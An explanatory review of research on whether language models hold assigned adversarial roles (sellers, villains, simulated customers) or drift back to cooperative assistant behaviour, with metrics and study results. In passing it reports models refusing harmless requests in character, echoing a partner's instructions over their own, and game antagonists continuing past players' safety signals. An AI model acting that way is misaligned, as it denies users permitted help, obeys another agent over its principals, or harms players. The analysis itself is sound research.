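# Do language models keep to an assigned adversarial role, or drift back to being a cooperative assistant?

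## What it means for an assigned opponent to persist or revert

Most people encounter a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, as a polite and helpful assistant. Developers also give these models other roles, some of which put them in conflict with the other party in the conversation, such as a hard bargainer, a villain in a story, an angry customer or a debater for a political party. An *assigned persona* is the identity, manner and aim that a prompt gives a model for a conversation, and an *adversarial persona* is one whose aim conflicts with the other party's. Researchers want to know whether a model with an adversarial persona keeps opposing the other party over a long exchange or drifts back to the cooperative behaviour of an assistant, which is called a *reversion*. Reversion is easy to confuse with several other kinds of failure and with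 one or two kinds of correct behaviour.

### Roles and defaults

Developers usually assign a role through the *system prompt*, text they place before anything the user writes. A typical one, from *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of how well models bargain, casts the model as the owner of a house that cost $155,000, with an asking price of $240,000, a minimum acceptable price of $225,000 and no urgency to sell. The model conditions on this text and on every line of conversation that follows, but its parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change.

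How a model behaves without an assigned role depends on its training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue, which requires it to simulate the many kinds of people who appear in them. During *post-training*, developers present dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. On this account, the Assistant is one of many characters the model can simulate, and post-training refined it and made it the default. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete the account is, but it suggests why a model might drop an adversarial role. The model can also simulate a hard bargainer, but only a paragraph of prompt instructs it to,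 whereas a whole phase of training reinforced the Assistant.

The *assistant default* is how the same model behaves in the same situation when nobody has assigned it a persona. Developers define defaults similarly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats default behaviour as what Claude does without other instructions, and it allows businesses that build on Claude to give it a persona. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as overridable starting points for when neither user nor developer has stated a preference. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its intentions. Measuring the actual default therefore requires a control run without the persona, called a *default baseline*.

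Suppose a developer tells a model to sell a used bicycle and hold out for a high price, and the model opens at $90. In the control run, the model gets the same bicycle and buyer but no instruction about how to bargain, and it opens at $60. The control has to keep the facts of the sale because, with an empty prompt, the model might never act as a seller, and its answers wouldn't show its default asking price.

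### Setting copies of one model against each other

The buyer can be a person, a script, another model or a second copy of the same model. In *self-play*, a researcher runs two copies of one model with different prompts and feeds each copy's replies to the other. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMA2-chat-70B in eight-round conversations in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Their prompts were mostly innocuous, such as "Always reply in French", but their method of checking whether the model still followed them would also work for a seller. For each round, they went back, replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question, had the model answer again, and scored the new answer with a short program. The probe never entered the original conversation, so the measurement did not disturb it.

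In self-play, each copy's context begins with its own system prompt, followed by its partner's lines as incoming messages and its own lines as replies. A copy playing the seller therefore receives the buyer's demands in the same position as messages from the user it was trained to help in post-training, which is reason enough to watch self-play closely. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) goes beyond self-play with a tournament in which five models each play buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for 25 pairings over the same 600 product listings. A researcher can then compare how a seller bargains with its own copy and with the four other models.

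Persistence matters because contests, simulations and tests between copies of a model give misleading results if one side quietly stops opposing the other. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service benchmark. They found that simulated customers were too cooperative by comparison, which inflated the service agents' success rates. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) warns that an agent can look strong with such customers and then fail with a frustrated or sceptical human.

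### Manner and aim

A role has a *manner*, which covers tone and what the agent claims to be, and an *aim*, which is what the agent tries to obtain. The bicycle seller's aim is to get the price it wants, and its manner might be gruff. An agent can lose either one and still keep the other.

Anthropic's constitution covers a case close to the seller's. Claude may negotiate for one person against another AI agent, possibly a second instance of Claude, that represents someone else. It should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. So a seller that thanks the buyer, sympathises about the budget and still wants $90 has kept its aim, even if its tone has softened. A researcher who scores only tone will misjudge this seller, as well as one that stays gruff for ten turns but gives up its aim by selling the bicycle for $55.

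An agent can also claim an identity that doesn't match its conduct. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an always-on agent named Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, whose software supplied the persona prompt only on the first turn of a session. In one experiment, ten such agents received a message that did not mention the name Paul. None treated Paul as somebody else, but all ten identified as Claude when then asked directly. Paul had no adversarial role, so the experiment is evidence about identity rather than persistence in opposing someone.

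It also shows that an agent can admit to being a language model without dropping its role. In a comparison group of 17 agents that kept the prompt on every turn, all 17 spoke as Paul while mentioning the underlying model. The consistency score in Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues' *Persistent Personas?* (2025) nevertheless counts such an admission against the agent.

In bargaining, models can keep the manner of an opponent while doing little to advance their own side's interests. The agents that Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately inferred the other side's preferences, but often made offers that catered to them without securing gains on their own top priorities. When the researchers required each agent to specify what it would ask for in return before making an offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the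 final agreements were no more efficient.

### Five ways the sale can go

The seller may ask for only $65 on the first turn, despite the instruction to hold out, and stay there. This is *weak adoption*, which means playing the role too mildly from the start, before any drift. Researchers who give the whole conversation a single score cannot tell weak adoption from a firm opening that later collapsed.

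Suppose a model playing a hard seller opens at $90 and comes down to $84, $78 and then $72, while the buyer offers no new argument and no more money. This is *persona drift*, a change over the turns, in any direction, away from the persona first shown. Reversion is persona drift toward the assistant default. Researchers use "persona drift" for opposite movements. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), it means growing divergence from an assigned role. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) and in Anthropic's work on the "Assistant Axis" (a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like it is), it means departure from the personality that the provider specified. A hard seller that turns helpful is therefore drifting under the first definition, but returning to its specified personality under the second.

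In a stranger failure, called *echoing*, a model drops its own role and speaks or decides as its partner's role would. For example, a seller might write, "I was hoping to spend less than that," and propose $50 for its own bicycle. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in which their agent followed its own prompt less as the rounds passed and began to follow its partner's. An echoing seller may end on the same low price as a reverting one, but it is acting like the buyer rather than a helpful assistant.

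The seller may also lower its price for a good reason. If the bicycle is worth $50 to the seller and the only buyer makes a final offer of $72, accepting earns $22 and refusing earns nothing. Had the buyer already offered $85, settling for $72 would be *accommodation*, giving the other side more than the aim and the payoffs justify. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because each side has private information. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a seller with a cost of $23.24 turns down $25 and asks for $35. The buyer offers $30, claiming that is its limit, and they settle there. Given what the seller could see, selling for $6.76 over cost was sensible. But the buyer was bluffing and had a hidden budget of $56, so a reader who knows the budget could easily mistake the seller's reasonable concession for accommodation.

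A seller can stay in role and still make concessions. The owner of the house can come down from $240,000 to $230,000, for example, because the floor is $225,000. Refusing to concede is weak evidence that a model is staying in role. Some models in *LLM Rationalis?* stayed rigid as sellers even when the scenario gave them a weak bargaining position, which looks more like insensitivity to the situation than a well-played role.

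### A simple index of reversion

A number helps to keep these cases apart. The following index is this text's own illustration and not a standard measure in the field:

R = (first behaviour − current behaviour) / (first behaviour − default behaviour)

R is the distance the agent has moved from its opening position, divided by the distance from that position to the default. The seller that opens at $90 and falls to $72, where the unprompted model asks $60, has moved $18 out of a possible $30, so R = 0.6.

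At R = 0 the seller still asks $90. At R = 1 it asks $60, the price the model would ask without the persona. A value above 1 means that the seller has gone past this default. For example, a price of $51 gives R = 1.3. Reversion alone cannot explain the extra $9 drop, but echoing or accommodation might. A value below 0 means that the seller has become more extreme, for example by raising its price to $96 (R = −0.2).

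The default has to be measured at the same turn as the current behaviour, because a model without a persona also changes over a long conversation. Suppose that by turn ten the unprompted model asks $72 instead of $60. A seller at $72 then has R = 1 and has lost its role completely, although the old baseline would have put it a little over halfway. If the unprompted model has instead dropped to $45, R is only 0.4. Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for this by running seven models with and without personas through dialogues of more than 100 rounds and testing both versions at ten points. In dialogues made up of practical tasks, the quality of general answers declined in the later rounds both with and without personas. Comparing a late persona score with an early baseline would have mixed changes in the persona with changes in the underlying model.

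The index has two weaknesses. First, when the seller's opening price is close to the default, the denominator is small, so a seller that slips from $63 to $60 gets the same R = 1 as one that drops from $90 to $60. R therefore has to be reported with the raw prices. Second, price alone usually can't show whether the seller is moving toward the default or toward the buyer, because both lie in the same direction. If the default is $60 and the buyer wants to pay $40, a fall from $90 to $72 is a step toward both. Separating the two explanations requires a second measure on which the default and the buyer differ. Tone would work if the buyer is insulting, since a seller that reverts should become courteous, while one that imitates the buyer should become rude.

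### What a claim of reversion needs

To say that an opponent reverted to the assistant default because of its training is to make four claims at once.

1. The agent adopted the role. Its first behaviour differed clearly from the default.
2. The role weakened over later turns, on the same measure.
3. The change went toward the assistant default, and not just away from the opening or toward the partner.
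4. Training caused the change. Context length, the partner and the payoffs did not.

Repeated measurement and a default baseline can establish the first three. The fourth is much harder to establish, because each rival cause can produce the same falling price. A long context might weaken any instruction, including one to speak French. Li and colleagues found that the share of the model's attention on the system prompt drops from one turn to the next, and they propose this as a cause of the drift they measured. In self-play, the partner's influence is another possible cause. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object to such designs because they mix the effect of length with the effect of two models influencing each other, and in their own dialogues the user's side comes from a shared pool of prepared messages. A researcher can rule out payoffs as a cause by choosing a game in which conceding never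 improves the model's payoff.

Fraile Navarro's agent meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. When the persona prompt was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions showed any sign of failure. When it was present only on the first turn, 37 of 40 did, and the identity that emerged was the trained default, Claude. The agent had the persona, lost it, and reverted to the assistant, but the software had stopped sending the prompt. Training can explain why the agent reverted to Claude in particular. To attribute the loss of the persona to training as well, a researcher would have to see an agent leave its role while the prompt was still in place.

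## Antagonistic roles played too mildly from the start

Models often adopt hostile roles only partially, and late in a conversation this looks the same as reversion. Suppose two models play the bicycle seller and a researcher reads only the tenth turn, where both ask $63. Without the adversarial instructions, the model asks $60, so both sellers appear to have reverted. But one opened at $90 and softened during the conversation, while the other opened at $65. A reminder at turn five might restore the first seller's role, but it is less likely to help the second, which opened low just after receiving its instructions.

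Failures in the first few turns are common. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, tested three models in five roles, among them a tutor, a financial adviser and the antagonist in a game. Another model, GPT-5-mini, played users whose goals put the role under pressure, such as a student who wants the full solution to an assignment due in an hour. A judge model checked every reply against the role's four rules. The conversations lasted eight turns, and across the tests the first violation came on average between turns 1.8 and 4.7. A researcher who looked only at turn eight would find plenty of broken roles and might well blame the length of the conversation. (Eight turns are also too few to reveal whatever goes wrong in much longer ones.)

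But an early failure can have causes other than weak adoption of the role. The game antagonist had to stay menacing and in character while respecting the player's safety signals and keeping its intensity suited to the genre. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly broke character in 73% of its conversations. These breaks clustered where players used the game's controls to interrupt the scene or stepped outside the story themselves, so Haiku may have been following the player's lead rather than playing the villain too mildly. Two open-weight models failed in the opposite way, continuing past the player's safety signals in 58% of conversations for Qwen3-32B and 62% for Gemma 4 31B. Ghate and colleagues hypothesize that a role is fragile where it conflicts with a trained habit, which would be helpfulness in most roles and caution in Haiku's case.

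### How well models play villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that measures how faithfully models portray good and bad characters. It has 800 fictional characters, with 200 each of moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The researchers balanced the groups because villains made up only 2.6% of the larger collection that the characters came from. Egoists put their own interests first and manipulate others without necessarily wishing them harm, whereas villains try to hurt people or cause chaos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the moral levels and labelled each character with traits from a list of 77.

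The prompt casts the model as an expert actor, names the character and requires all output to keep to the character's persona and tone. It then gives a character profile and a description of the scene. For Joffrey Baratheon, the profile describes a cruel and capricious young king, and the scene places him in a royal procession surrounded by a starving crowd. The actor framing presents the villainy as a performance, which Yi and colleagues hoped would distinguish a model that can't play the part from one that refuses to engage with the material.

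Judge models then go through the dialogue, list each inconsistency with the character and give it a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest single severity and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to slip. Suppose a character speaks four times, and the judge deducts 2 points for one lapse and 1 point for another. Then D = 3, Dₘ = 2 and T = 4, so S = 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9.

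Average scores fell at every step down the moral scale, regardless of how the prompt was worded or whether the models used reasoning.

| Condition | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Prompt says "you are the character" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Prompt says "you are playing the role" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
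| Seven models without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| The same seven with reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Most of the decline, 0.43 points, occurs between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Villains score only 0.09 points below egoists. Among the models that Yi and colleagues single out, the drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Models portrayed villains very slightly worse when they reasoned before answering, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the problem.

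The decline from paragons to villains is consistent but not enormous, at 0.59 points. Each point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so one more minor lapse per character would account for most of the decline.

S also covers a whole dialogue, so it doesn't distinguish weak adoption from later drift. Single-turn tests avoid this problem because the model has had no time to drift from the role. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test of five open-weight models, using 211 characters and an existing interview test called PersonaGym. Across the models, moral characters averaged 4.64 to 4.80, and immoral ones scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower. This is fairly direct evidence of weak adoption, although one of the five ratings behind the score is for toxicity control, where a villain might lose points for being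 convincing.

### Whether safety training is to blame

Yi and colleagues attribute the weak villains to safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful, deceptive and manipulative output. They found that negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. They also ranked 18 models and model variants as villains and compared the ranking with a public leaderboard for general chat. Claude Opus 4.1, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, was near the top of that leaderboard but came 16th as a villain. GLM-4.6 was tenth on the leaderboard and first as a villain, with a score of 2.96.

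The explanation is plausible, but a ranking can't establish it. The models come from different companies and differ in data, size and training methods, any of which could affect how well a model writes villains. Yi and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after post-training, which would be a direct test. Their judge is also a model, and it might give a villain a lower score for being unpleasant. The score measures how far a portrayal falls short of the profile, and a villain can fall short without becoming more like an assistant.

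The figures for individual traits fit the explanation only loosely. Among villains, "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.74 and "Cruel" had 3.33, although loyalty should be easier for a model with prosocial training to portray. The test had 23 loyal villains and 181 cruel ones, and each character has several traits, so the loyal villains may have been hard to play for some other reason. But "Loyal" also had a fairly high penalty among the paragons, 3.43.

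Individual characters fit the theory just as poorly. Kate from *East of Eden* and Lilith from *City of Glass* are both labelled malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, though Kate is also labelled cold and Lilith wise. Kate's average penalty was 3.70, while Lilith's was 1.89. The four shared traits can't explain why Kate was so much harder to play.

The sharpest drop in scores came at the egoists. If models mainly balked at harm, it should have come at the villains, who set out to hurt people. This suggests that models have more trouble portraying selfishness and manipulation than malice. Training a model to be helpful and honest could have this effect, but so could the difficulty of writing a character who hides what he wants.

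In the failure that Yi and colleagues describe in most detail, a model replaced scheming with open hostility. The scene has Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, try to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 had the two probe each other with smiles and hints. Claude's version portrays the villains poorly, but a researcher who measured only hostility would have counted it as a success. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalize deceptive language more than plain aggression, which would make shouting easier for a model to write than scheming.

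Two of the judge's other complaints about the same scene fit assistant training better, because assistants offer information freely and a schemer would withhold it. Maeve gives away the location of a key for very little in return, and Erawan reveals a sensitive piece of family history.

Jun and colleagues came closer to a real test by comparing two training stages of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The earlier version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later version had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers raters prefer. Both versions acted out 18-turn scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o scored the results. In scenes with at most one immoral character, fidelity to the characters rose slightly after DPO, from 15.88 to 16.67. In scenes with two or three immoral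 characters, it fell by almost half, from 13.44 to 7.01.

This is good evidence that preference training can weaken villains, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. On the overall score, which also covers how human the characters seem and how good the story is, the gap between the two kinds of scene grew from 4.53 points before DPO to 7.63 after it, so more than half of the final gap was already there. Some of that earlier gap might come from supervised fine-tuning, which is also part of post-training, but the comparison doesn't include a model without post-training. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to portray regardless of training.

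They also addressed the worry about model judges with a separate experiment, in which they changed how a model chooses its words to amplify the immoral parts of a character's profile. When Qwen3-8B played the parts, GPT-4o's fidelity score for scenes with mostly immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, whereas a judge that simply preferred nice characters should have lowered its scores. This is reassuring about GPT-4o in their scenes, but it doesn't show that the judges in Moral RolePlay are reliable.

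To check that morality itself made the difference, Jun and colleagues rewrote good characters as bad ones and bad characters as good ones. With Qwen3-235B, turning good characters bad lowered the scene score by 22.17 points, but turning bad ones good raised it by only 3.47. The original gap between the two kinds of scene was 8.40 points, so the loss is surprisingly large and the gain surprisingly small. One possible reason is that rewriting damages a profile, perhaps by making it less coherent. If the damage lowers the score equally in both directions and simply adds to the effect of morality, then morality still has a substantial effect of about 12.8 points, and the damage accounts for about 9.4.

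Models also seem to portray unpleasant personalities more easily than immoral motivations. Scores held up fairly well as more of the characters in a scene had immoral personality traits. They fell most steeply when the characters' motivations were immoral, especially their goals and moral outlook.

### Customers who stay interested

A reluctant customer is a more ordinary opponent than a villain, and developers need convincing simulated ones to test sales agents. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones who had money at stake. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Payment records showed that 793 of the parents bought.

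Chen used a *teacher-forced* design, in which the model always continues from the real conversation and never from its own earlier replies. At points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a customer's messages, Chen gave the model the conversation so far and a demographic profile of the family, and had it write the customer's next message. A labelling model then rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The design suits the study of weak adoption because the simulated customer has no earlier messages of its own to drift from.

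The main test covered 374 conversations. Among customers who ended up not buying, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated messages were also more likely to consider a purchase (40.1%, against 21.9% of the real ones), though in both groups the customer was on the point of buying in 4.3% of messages. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost, and where another wrote "No need", the simulated parent asked to hear more. A simulator built on a DeepSeek model showed much the same pattern.

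The simulated customers showed the most excess interest after a sales pitch. They considered buying in 75.2% of their replies to a pitch, compared with 45.3% for real customers. A developer who tuned a sales agent on these simulated customers would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

Chen then subtracted the real customer's stage from the simulated one's. Simulated non-buyers were on average 0.40 stages too keen and simulated buyers 0.09, a contrast of 0.30 after rounding. Chen next told the model that it was free to be uninterested, curt or impatient, or not to respond at all. Resistance among non-buyers rose from 11.6 percentage points below the real figure to 1.7 points below it. But the contrast fell only from 0.304 to 0.285, because buyers were now 0.19 stages too reluctant while non-buyers were still 0.10 stages too keen.

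The model receives the same conversation as the real customer, but only the customer knows how interested she is. Chen's conclusion that the model lacks a way of behaving rather than information therefore doesn't follow. Suppose two parents have had the same conversation so far. One is fed up, writes "Busy" (stage 0) and never pays. The other writes "How much?" (stage 3) and later pays. A simulator that was right about such parents on average would write each reply half the time, for a mean stage of 1.5. On average, it would be 1.5 stages too keen for the parent who never pays and 1.5 stages too reluctant for the one who does. That is a contrast of 3 between the two, without any bias toward cooperation.

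Some contrast is therefore unavoidable for a simulator that can't tell who will buy, and the errors that remained after Chen's remedy closely resemble this case. The lack of resistance under the original prompt is better evidence of weak adoption, and rewording the prompt corrected most of it. The original prompt included the family's circumstances and an instruction to write brief, colloquial messages, but no instruction to be reluctant. Chen's experiment therefore mainly shows how a model portrays an ordinary customer when the prompt doesn't mention that customers can say no. A model explicitly told to resist might do better from the start.

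### Politeness and pushback

Simulated customers were also too pleasant in other comparisons. The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues covered 31 simulators and 165 tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. When the service agent failed them, people were more likely to complain that this was ridiculous, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

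Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a similar difference in retail tasks. Expressions such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of people's. But simulated customers didn't make every task easier. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Part of that difference is probably chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

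A speaker can be polite and still pursue an antagonistic goal. The human figures are also somewhat unreliable, because the people in both studies were acting out written instructions too. Someone pretending to have lost a booking may well be calmer than someone who has really lost one. If so, the true gap would be larger.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* by using three months of real behaviour logs from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, including chats between shoppers and customer service. Real shoppers often expressed strong negative emotions, while simulated ones stayed mostly neutral or positive. The researchers attribute this to post-training but didn't test that explanation. Their simulators also greatly overestimated how often users would take actions such as liking a video or buying a product, which excessive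 courtesy can't easily explain.

Prompts written to correct these faults have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more humanlike, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. An instruction to limit politeness worked better for Seshadri and colleagues, bringing simulated results closer to human ones for some of the groups the simulators had represented worst.

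Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most simulated users argue more than real users do, which suggests that they are not simply too nice. The study selected moments from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI assistants, when the assistant had clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed a view the user had stated. Given the same conversation, five simulators each wrote the user's next message. A judge model then decided whether each message pushed back, meaning that it disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's own position.

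| Simulated user | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Real users in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 20.5% and 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% and 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 21.4% and 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 21.2% and 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 21.2% and 9.4% |

A simulator can push back too much or too little overall, or it can fail to push back more when the assistant disagrees. Real users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement. Luna pushed back equally often after both. The difference was 8 points for Sol, 17 for Sonnet and 20 for Opus. These three came reasonably close to real users' sensitivity, but all three pushed back far too often. Only Haiku pushed back less than people did. Huang ran the Claude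 simulators on just 200 conversations, so their figures are rough.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's view, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if a judge model considered the view correct and 58.1% of the time if the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that the argument failed, contradicting the position it was supposed to hold.

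Luna also adopted its role weakly, but less obviously. It argued enough, but like an assistant correcting a mistake rather than a person defending an opinion. When Huang told it to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its pushback against endorsements of incorrect views fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but its pushback against incorrect challenges hardly changed (53.7% to 52.0%). Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement.

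The comparison between Luna and real users depends somewhat on the judge, which comes from the same family of models as Luna. On samples of 100 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 also judged Luna to be less sensitive than real users, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 found almost no difference. If the main result holds, it matters for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give in when users disagree with them. Huang points out that a simulated user like Luna applies pressure mostly when the assistant is wrong and ought to give in.

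## How an assigned persona fades over a long dialogue

A model can adopt a role convincingly in its first reply and still lose it later. Li and colleagues developed an early way to detect this, a self-play test with a probe question in each round, and many later experiments resemble it. For the test, they wrote 100 system prompts that set, for example, an agent's language, character or answer format. Each prompt had its own program to score answers from 0 to 1.

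### Eight rounds between two copies of a model

One of their examples pairs an agent whose prompt is "Always reply in French" with a second copy of the model that is prompted to respond joyfully. The joyful copy opens by asking what the agent thinks of celebrity culture. The probe question is "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a language-detection program estimates the probability that the agent's answer is in French. If the estimate is close to 1 in the first round and 0.5 in the eighth, the agent has drifted.

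Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompts markedly less in later rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts more closely, but its score still dropped by 10%. Both models are several years old, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast current models drift.

The agent also began to follow its partner's prompt. The researchers detected this by asking the agent its partner's probe question. In the example, the French-speaking agent would be asked to describe its most disappointing experience, and a second program would score how positive the answer sounds. A cheerful answer follows the partner's prompt, even though the agent has never seen that prompt.

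This makes the drift hard to interpret. An agent that switches from French to English may be returning to its default language, or it may be copying an English-speaking partner. Li and colleagues also ran the test with a partner that had no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's prompt did not explain the drift. But a copy of the model without a prompt talks like an ordinary assistant, much as the agent does by default, so imitation and reversion would still produce the same result.

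### A hundred rounds against a default baseline

Luz de Araujo and colleagues removed the second model and added a default baseline, so their study is the most direct test of reversion. They tested small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the bumbling manager Michael Scott and villains such as Gaston, HAL 9000 and the witch Mary Sibley.

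The dialogues had 102 user messages and came in two types. In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, fears and ambitions. In the task dialogues, the user made requests that real people had put to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Every dialogue ran twice with the messages in a different order, for a total of 36 dialogues per model, including those without a persona. The persona prompt stayed in place throughout, and even the longest dialogues fitted within the models' context windows. Fraile Navarro's agent lost its persona because its software stopped sending the prompt, but that can't explain any loss of the persona in these dialogues.

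| Measure | Interviews | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character in ordinary replies | Clearly lower only in the final rounds | Clearly lower from round 7, with no recovery |
| Personality profile | Moves toward the no-persona model | Moves further toward it |
| Answers to questions about the character | Worse at every later test | Worse at every later test |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rises toward the baseline, and further than in task dialogues | Rises toward the baseline |
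| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises | Falls |

Most of these changes go in the direction that reversion predicts. The personality profiles, which come from interviews about five broad traits such as agreeableness, moved away from the character's known profile and toward that of the same model without a persona. Refusals changed similarly. Gemma 3 27B answered a question about killing someone painfully in the voice of the vampire Lestat when there was no prior conversation, but refused after 102 interview questions.

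The researchers also looked for combinations of words that distinguished a character's replies from those of the no-persona model. For Gemini as Gaston, one such pattern was "Gaston" together with "fights", while "As an AI" was typical of the model without a persona. Over the dialogues, the characters' patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common. Some of this would happen without any drift, because the software chose patterns that were unusually distinctive in the first set of replies, and a new set would probably contain fewer of them. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a new search on the final replies, and found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%).

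The reversion was therefore substantial but incomplete. Most of the patterns remained after a conversation longer than 99.99% of those in the WildChat collection. Because this figure is a count of patterns rather than a distance, it doesn't translate into a value of 0.41 for the reversion index R. In a comparison of three size classes, each step up in size reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 points.

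Two of the results fit reversion less well. On a test of following precise instructions, such as using at least four different conjunctions, the characters and the baseline became more alike in long task dialogues because the baseline got worse. So a shrinking gap between a persona and the baseline is, by itself, weak evidence that the persona has changed.

At the start, the characters refused harmless requests more often than the baseline did, so a return to the default should have lowered their refusal rate. The rate fell in the task dialogues but rose in the interviews. Some of the later refusals may show that the model was still playing its role. After 102 interview questions, Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give out Minnie Mouse's home address and complained that Juno was nobody's personal assistant. Without a persona, the model explained where Minnie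 lives in the stories.

Even so, the experiment meets the first three conditions for a claim of reversion: the models adopted their roles, lost some of them, and moved mostly toward a baseline measured at the same point. This happened with the prompt in place and without a second model to imitate. The experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of a long context, which may dilute the persona prompt.

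### Simulated students with ADHD

The steepest decline comes from a test of newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend, an attentive listener who asks open questions. After every four messages, four judge models read only those messages and rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. The researchers were testing ways to prevent drift, but they ran 200 conversations without any of them for comparison.

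In those 200 conversations, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, after 28 messages. It dropped by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points from each rating to the next, so about 40% of the total decline had happened by the student's fourth reply. A researcher who took the first measurement at that point might mistake this early drift for a persona that was weak from the start.

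The researchers left out students with mild symptoms and students with no assigned symptoms, because earlier work had found that these hardly drift. That is reasonable in a test of remedies for drift, but it removes the default baseline. The experiment alone therefore can't show that the students were becoming more like the student the model plays by default.

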